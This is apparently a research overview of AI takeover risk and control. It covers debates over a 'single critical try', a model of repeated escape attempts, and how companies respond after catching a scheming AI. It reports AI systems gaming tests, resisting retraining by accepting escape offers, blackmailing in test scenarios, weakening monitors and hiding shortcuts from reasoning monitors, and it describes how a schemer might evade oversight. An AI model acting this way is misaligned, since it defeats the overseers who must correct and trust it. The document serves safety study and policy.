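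He thought researchers could use ordinary scientific methods on much of the problem. They could study small-scale models of alignment failures, work toward standards for understanding AIs that they could not yet meet, and investigate open theoretical questions. He also disputed that deception would prevent this, arguing that researchers could study how an AI might change its behaviour to look more aligned before any AI did so dangerously. Solving that problem would let them see and study other alignment problems.

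Christiano also expected the change in conditions to be less drastic than Yudkowsky did. Developers can keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so they do not have to rely on training done when it was much less intelligent. Training also favours AIs that do impressive things, so an AI that hid its abilities would tend to lose out to one that used them. This makes hidden abilities less likely, but it does much less to rule out hidden aims, because an AI can impress its developers while waiting for a chance to betray them.

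Yet Christiano was far from confident that people would succeed. Companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. Experience also will not make clear which small-scale failures resemble the large one. He concluded that having a single critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science. He thought there was a good chance that a catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist.

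Christiano's criticism of Yudkowsky was somewhat exaggerated. *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list of dangers Christiano was answering, does not claim that any of the difficulties would be impossible to overcome with a hundred years and repeated tries. Yudkowsky also wrote there that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, as a commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out, though the commenter found the rest of the list extremely negative about the value of that information. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky states outright that NASA learned from its earlier probes, though it had not learned enough.

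One of his defenders compared the misunderstanding to answering someone who asks whether a painter will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent by saying that selling pictures brings in money. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July incident, agreed that the question was how much experience with earlier AIs would carry over, but he did not think *Irretrievability* contained arguments that could settle it. Sam Marks thought preparation with weaker AIs could substantially reduce the probability of catastrophe. It might include alignment research, protecting society against attacks and getting as much useful safety work as possible out of the AIs themselves. He said he would be "shocked" if he and Yudkowsky agreed on the value of such preparation.

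In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave his own rough estimates. If there were one critical try, and people were as optimistic about their project as they usually are, he would expect them to succeed about two-thirds of the time. But he expected several tries, as each generation of AIs built the next. If two independent tries each had those odds, the chance of both succeeding would be 44%. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AIs work and pressure from competitors, he thought the companies' current plans had perhaps an 80% or 90% chance of failing. His overall estimate of catastrophe was lower because governments might agree on good rules.

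Kokotajlo also described ways to improve the odds. Realistic tests that an AI can't recognise as tests would let people face similar situations before the eventual critical try. Several layers of monitoring, and agreements that reward AIs for cooperating, would make that try less critical, because people might survive a failure.

### Dividing the leap into small steps

A more optimistic proposal is to have each generation of AIs align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the example of an agent that developers can trust with research tasks that would take an expert 12 months. They would ask it to build an agent they could trust with 24-month tasks, and the new agent would build the next. The essay argues that many small steps are not equivalent to one large step, because the AIs would put more work into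 checking their successors as the successors became more capable.

The first agent would only have to follow instructions on research tasks much like those in its training, so it would not need to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Each generation might also be better aligned than the last, so that small defects at the start could disappear instead of accumulating. The proposal depends heavily on this, because if later generations repaired nothing, good alignment could be lost over many handovers, just as misaligned aims could.

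A reader objected that the plan needs a solution to alignment before it can begin. Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, where software can at least check whether it altered a test. Developers would find it much harder to judge whether an agent's alignment research made its successor more obedient or only better at avoiding oversight. According to the essay, agents may already be scheming by the time they can do difficult research, but this is uncertain, and it is unclear why Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of it.

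Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue in their book that an AI of human ability could not solve the alignment problem, and that people could not trust an AI smart enough to solve it unless they had already aligned that AI. The optimists reply that thousands of agents of roughly human ability might together do enough. That depends on whether the research can be divided among many agents. This is a question about how science works, and neither side can answer it by thinking about a takeover.

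### What the sides share and what 2026 adds

The two sides agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Yudkowsky, Shlegeris and Christiano all accept that AIs may become able to take over and that people can't safely rehearse the real situation. Barak avoids speaking of a single moment or a single AI, but he agrees that AIs deeply integrated into infrastructure could do almost unlimited damage if they all turned malicious at once. No one in these debates claims that people can learn nothing from earlier AIs, or assumes that companies will act on what they learn.

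Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagree about how many important things will change at about the same time, how well methods developed on weaker AIs will survive those changes, and whether safeguards will fail together. Their main disagreement is about whether AIs will already be working against people when they become able to take over. If so, Yudkowsky's argument is strong even if progress is slow, but otherwise it gives much less reason to expect disaster, as Shlegeris maintains. There is still a single critical try in either case, because developers could discover too late that they were wrong about the AIs' motives. That is a reason to demand very good evidence about those motives beforehand.

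The incidents of 2026 support Barak's prediction that AIs would fail visibly, and in increasingly serious ways, well before they could take over. They are much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had cited visible failures himself and whose argument is about AIs that can take over.

The same incidents are evidence against the more hopeful account of redundant safeguards, in which any one alarm leads people to shut the AI down. People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but each time the testing continued or soon resumed. Barak thought people might miss their many chances by failing to respond to such signs. OpenAI later paused some of its training and extended its monitoring. This was a real improvement, but it came in response to failures that OpenAI had seen, and Christiano worries about failures that do no visible harm until it is too late.

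The evidence is mixed on whether AIs can tell a test from a real opportunity. Newer Claude models more often said they were being tested, which is a mild version of the satellite with two modes. But the agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests badly misjudged their situation. Researchers can evidently still mislead the models of 2026 about their situation, so the experiments on weaker AIs that Shlegeris wants are possible now, though nobody knows for how much longer.

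## What changes when an AI is caught

Catching a misaligned AI ends its chances only if people then withdraw it or retrain it so that it no longer has the goal of taking over. If they only stop one attempt, the AI still has the same goal and can try again. The number of chances it gets therefore depends on what people do after catching it as well as on how good their monitors are.

Being caught could still be a serious setback for a scheming AI. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* uses "escaping" to cover a model copying out its weights, hacking the data centre or doing something else that is hard to reverse. Once a company has seen one real escape attempt, it can withdraw the model or make the next attempt much harder, so the first serious attempt matters a great deal to the model too. The essay advises safety researchers to concentrate on the period before the first catch, and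 to count a catch as a success. This advice depends on companies making good use of what they catch.

### A simple model of repeated attempts

Purely as an illustration, suppose a misaligned AI keeps attempting to take over. Each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. People catch it with probability *c*, and a catch leads to lasting correction with probability *f*. All other attempts fail and leave the AI free to try again.

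The series can end in only two ways. On any attempt, the AI succeeds with probability *s*, or people catch and correct it with probability *cf*. The attempts in between don't affect which comes first, so the probability that the AI succeeds before people correct it is

*s* / (*s* + *cf*).

The table uses a 1% chance of success per attempt.

| Chance of catching each attempt | Catches that lead to correction | Chance that the AI succeeds first | Average number of catches before the end |
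|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | Half | 9% | 1.8 |
| 20% | One in ten | 33% | 6.7 |
| 99% | One in ten | 9% | 9.1 |

A company that catches 20% of attempts and corrects the AI after every catch is safer than one that catches 99% but corrects the AI after only one catch in ten. In the third row, the company catches the AI nearly seven times on average and still loses one time in three, so a long record of catches doesn't prove that a company is safe.

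The model assumes that the odds stay constant, that the attempts are independent, and that the AI learns nothing from failing, never gives up and isn't replaced for other reasons. The assumption of constant odds is probably the most misleading, because AI companies keep making their AIs more capable. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the 5% in the first row becomes 16% and the 33% in the third becomes 79%. A company that responds slowly gives the AI time to improve. If the AI also gets better at hiding, *c* falls and its overall chance of success rises further.

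People can also learn from catching an AI. *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a hypothetical company that catches 99% of attempts, while the other 1% succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, an AI that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of escaping. If every catch halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the total chance of escape is about 2%. The company gets most of the benefit of correcting the AI even though the AI's motive remains, but it has to learn something useful from nearly every catch.

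An AI that makes many attempts also risks revealing itself early. According to the same essay, if an AI makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over the time it is in use, and people carefully check everything it does in the first 0.25% of that time, there is a 92% chance that they check at least one attempt, though they might not recognise it. An AI that expected to lose everything if caught once would have reason to try much less often, and the company would then have few catches to learn from.

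For a catch to lead to correction, people have to recognise the behaviour as misalignment, decide to act on it, act in time and choose a remedy that works. If each of these four steps had a 56% chance, independently of the others, *f* would be about 10%. A company could therefore end up in the third row of the table without being unusually careless at any step.

### Recognising misalignment

*Catching AIs red-handed* sets a high standard for what counts as catching an AI. In its example, three copies of a model do things that, taken together, would be very hard to blame on an accident. The first writes code that subtly adds a weakness to a company's security software, the second reviews the code and carefully avoids any test that would expose the weakness, and the third tries to use the weakness to gain full control of a computer in the data centre.

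Real evidence is often weaker. An attempt may fail because a later copy doesn't notice what an earlier one began, or a safeguard may block a single command without alerting anyone to the rest of the plan. People then see only some odd behaviour with several possible explanations. The agent may have misread its instructions, imitated a story, or been too eager to finish its task. OpenAI suggested that something like eagerness to finish the task explained why agents weakened its monitoring, but admitted that it was not satisfied with this explanation.

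Harmless explanations will often be correct, which makes them easy to accept when they are wrong. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is scheming. It then sees an incident that has a 50% chance of happening in a given month if the model is scheming, and a 10% chance if it is only overeager. The company should now put the probability of scheming at 36%. That is alarming, but an executive who doesn't want to stop can still truthfully say that the model probably isn't scheming.

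Two more incidents of the same strength would raise the probability to 93%, if they were independent. But if engineers treated each incident as a separate bug, fixed it and went back to their original view of the model, they would start from 10% every time and never get past 36%, however many incidents they saw. Patching a fault makes this reset easier than denying the fault does, because everyone can see that the problem has gone away. Closing the route an agent used is necessary, but it doesn't explain why the agent wanted to use it.

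A scheming AI could also exploit people's tendency to focus on the failures they have seen. It might make deliberately clumsy attempts to lead a company to feel safe or work on the wrong safeguards. *Catching AIs red-handed* argues that this probably wouldn't be a good strategy against a company that anticipated it, because the AI would eventually have to make a serious attempt, and each fake one would give people a reason to stop using the AI.

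### Deciding to withdraw the model

Much of Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted models assumed that a company would stop using a model once it was confident that the model was scheming. When that work began in mid-2023, there seemed to be an appetite for AI regulation in the United States, and companies were talking semi-seriously about having outsiders review their safety arguments before they used dangerous models. In Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Shlegeris says companies now seem fairly unlikely to stop using a model they have caught scheming.

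He thinks that even a responsible company might keep using an AI it had caught. If other developers' AIs posed a greater danger, and the company could use its own model to reduce that danger drastically, withdrawing it could make the world less safe. A company without this justification might also keep using its AI, and it would give the same reason. Any developer can say that its rivals are more reckless, and the people making the judgement have a great deal to lose if they decide to stop.

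*Catching AIs red-handed* predicts that many people with a stake in the model will strongly oppose a shutdown. Customers' contracts may penalise the company if the model is unavailable, so the essay recommends a clause that lets the company suspend access when it finds evidence of an escape attempt. It also recommends that companies promise in advance to stop using a model that has tried to escape. It acknowledges that this may sound like an absurdly weak request, but argues that a company without a settled procedure would have to overcome that opposition during an emergency. A company whose agents do most of its programming would also lose much of its workforce by shutting the model down.

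Continuing to use the model might also look reasonable. Redwood Research describes a company that initially sees a 25% chance that its model is scheming, and a 10% chance that it would escape if it were, for a total risk of 2.5%. The company then catches an escape attempt, which makes it certain that the model is scheming. But it finds that several safeguards would each have stopped the attempt, and it uses the example to strengthen them. It now puts the chance of escape at 2%, slightly lower than before the catch.

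Redwood Research calls this an optimistic story and notes that an attempt might instead reveal that the model had come far too close to succeeding. The calculation also depends heavily on the company's confidence in its safeguards. If the catch had lowered the chance of escape only from 10% to 5%, the total risk would have doubled from 2.5% to 5%. Shlegeris roughly estimates that continuing to use a known schemer, with similar safeguards and good use of every catch, would add one to five times the risk that the company had already run.

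Shlegeris thinks a reasonable company that catches its AI scheming should, at minimum, disclose the discovery publicly and stop virtually all use of that model and of every model at least about as capable. It should resume only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest believes that resuming is the company's best way to reduce risk. Before resuming, it should announce the decision, the reasons and the group's members. Shlegeris applies this rule even when the company thinks it has found out why the scheming arose and fixed it in a new model. He guesses that companies that kept using known schemers would not be this responsible.

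Stopping the similar models matters because a company that withdraws one model usually replaces it with another. If the two had much the same training, the replacement may share the aims that people have just discovered. Withdrawing the first model would then end its chances to take over, but the danger would remain, and the formula would have to be applied again from the start to the replacement, which would probably be more capable.

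### Training on the failures people have found

Instead of withdrawing a model, a developer can train it not to repeat what it did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over to other situations in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the unethical option 22% of the time.

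The researchers generated thousands of scenarios much like the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined the opportunity, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used answers that explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much training text, it fell to about 1%.

The training almost eliminated misbehaviour in these scenarios, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered situations unlike those in the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model whose training included scenarios of this kind, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

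The researchers had much more success with training that did not resemble the test. In the training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, so the AI never had an opportunity to do wrong. About 3 million tokens of this text produced the same improvement as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in an older version of the automated audit. To improve the advice, Claude rewrote each answer before training to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, nearly as often as with no extra training.

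This is good evidence that training can improve a model's behaviour beyond the cases people have caught. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the fault seems to have had a simpler cause. Almost all the safety training for that generation of models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no actions to take on a computer. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on ideas about how an AI would act, learned from text it saw earlier in training, including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Filling a gap in a model's training may be much easier than removing an aim that the model is trying to protect.

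Researchers can also keep finding new failures after fixing the old ones. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but also concerning behaviour by agents in other simulated jobs, such as altering records, hiding a code change and deliberately mislabelling a transcript.

### Training a model to hide

Retraining could do harm if it makes the next attempt harder to catch. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, the Anthropic researcher describes an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The researchers found inputs other than the trigger that also produced the bad behaviour, and trained the model to stop misbehaving on them. This worked for inputs of that kind, but the model misbehaved on the real trigger as often as before. Hubinger limited the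 conclusion to that situation, and a planted behaviour may be unlike one that arises naturally. Even so, a company that had found only the other inputs would have believed its remedy had worked.

Google found a related problem in the written reasoning that monitors depend on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

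During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. People who judged the training by the words alone would have thought it had succeeded. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

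If the 26% increase is a fair measure of shortcuts taken, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to signs of shortcuts, not a direct count. But there is no evidence in the figures that the penalty made the model take fewer shortcuts.

OpenAI researchers had found the same danger in 2025. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a mild penalty based on a model's reasoning made the model more capable and better behaved. But with too much of this training, agents learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. The researchers concluded that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour in exchange for reasoning they can monitor.

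Such training can reduce *c* in the formula without changing the AI's aims. If only one catch in ten leads to correction, and the failed remedies reduce the chance of catching each attempt from 20% to 5%, the AI's chance of succeeding before it is corrected doubles from 33% to 67%.

Shlegeris explains why it is hard to predict what training would do to a model that the company had caught scheming. Before the catch, training puts no pressure on the model's aims, because a schemer that behaves well earns the same rewards as an aligned model. With a huge number of caught attempts to train on, there would be strong pressure against scheming. A company that has caught only a few attempts is somewhere in between, and only experiments can show how much those few would change. He expects such training to work eventually, but says it might take hundreds or thousands of examples. (People might be able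 to produce many of them by varying the situation in which they caught the first.)

A model might also infer from the training that people had caught it, and switch to a different method or hide more carefully. Redwood Research therefore suggests that a company may do better to use the first few examples to improve its monitors rather than to train the model. This protects the company's ability to detect the next attempt, but the model keeps its motive for longer.

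The prospect of retraining could provoke an AI to attempt escape. Astral Codex Ten's *Claude Fights Back* describes an experiment in which a supposed rogue employee offered to help Claude escape. Claude never considered the offer in normal circumstances. When the researchers told it that Anthropic was going to make it evil, it accepted 35% of the time, and 63% of the time after some training. Claude wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to avoid retraining. The scenario was artificial, and Claude was resisting a change for the worse, but an AI with bad aims would have the same reason to resist being corrected.

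### When the response comes too late

The right remedy can still come too late to prevent serious harm. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes this time limit in its definition of losing control inside an AI company. People have lost control if they can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop what AI is doing to the company's code, computers or tests in time to prevent such harm. A company with a working off switch could therefore still have lost control if nobody would press it soon enough.

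The paper applies methods that engineers use to analyse hazards in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods look for dangers that arise from how the parts of a system interact, even when every part works as designed. The researchers applied them to an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents, with a coding agent, automated monitors and human reviewers. One concern was that the agent acts much faster than the monitoring, which has a 30-minute delay. An agent that issues a command every two seconds can issue 900 in that time. The monitor may correctly flag the first command as dangerous, but too late to prevent the rest.

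How fast people have to respond depends on what the AI is attempting. If it is about to send its weights to an outside computer, they may have only minutes. If it has altered the training data for its successor, they may have weeks, until the company begins to rely on the new model. A weekly review could catch the altered data in time but would be too slow to stop the weights from being sent. Making every response faster would be expensive, so a company has to know which actions it can't undo and automatically hold those until someone has checked them.

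Speed also depends on who is allowed to act. Carlucci and colleagues searched the companies' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws for who is responsible for each important decision. They found nobody named who can pause or restrict internal use, or who must report incidents. They did find someone authorized to expand a model's use temporarily before an audit, but nobody authorized to reduce it.

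This finding covers only public documents, and companies may well have assigned these duties internally. But if an engineer who sees an alarm has to find out who can stop a run, and that person has to consult others, a response that should take minutes can take days. The engineer may also hesitate because of the cost of stopping work. Letting on-call staff pause a run, and agreeing not to punish them for false alarms, would remove much of this delay.

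### What companies have to tell outsiders

If a company explains away what it has caught, a government or the public might still press it to act if they find out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared how far United States and European Union laws covered companies' internal use of AI as of January 2026. It found that companies had to report some information about this use, but regulators had little means of discovering what the companies left out.

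California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and explicitly addresses internal use. As of January 2026, it required developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, review their safety frameworks every year, and report safety incidents within 15 days. It also protected certain employees who reported dangers. However, it did not require developers to submit the test results behind the summaries, and it set up no independent way to verify the summaries. Some duties depended on whether a company used a model "extensively", which the law did not define.

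The quarterly summaries can keep regulators informed about gradual changes, but they are too slow for an emergency. A company that began using a far more capable model the day after one summary might not have to describe it for almost three months, because the law didn't say which changes required an earlier update. Incidents must be reported within 15 days, but the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days of the first commands on its servers. A report on that schedule can help outsiders judge a company's response, but it will usually come too late for them to take part in it.

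The European Union's position was less clear. Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The main exception is for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. An agent that also maintains the company's commercial software seems to fall outside that exception, but a company might argue that the exception covers an agent working only on new models.

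The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. As of January 2026, the code required a detailed report on a model when the company placed it on the market. For a model used only inside the company, the main document was the company's general safety framework, which contains much less detail about any one model. A company whose most capable model is unreleased, like Anthropic with Model 2, could therefore be required to tell regulators less about that model than about the weaker ones it sells. Companies still had to report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life. They also had to reassess a model when its abilities changed materially, but they decided for themselves which changes were material.

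New York adopted the RAISE Act, a law similar to California's, in December 2025. It required developers to register and to report incidents within 72 hours. Registration let regulators know which companies to ask, but it did not reveal which models a company was using internally, and the law did not protect whistleblowers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would have let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights. But the version introduced would have let the government enforce it only once a company released a system to outsiders.

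Kwon and Casper point out that governments don't rely on this kind of self-reporting in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators have inspectors at the plants with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their plans and results to regulators before and during trials. An AI company that catches its model trying to escape will usually be the only one that knows. Under the laws in force in January 2026, outsiders would learn of it only if the company recognised the event as an incident and reported it, or if an employee spoke up.
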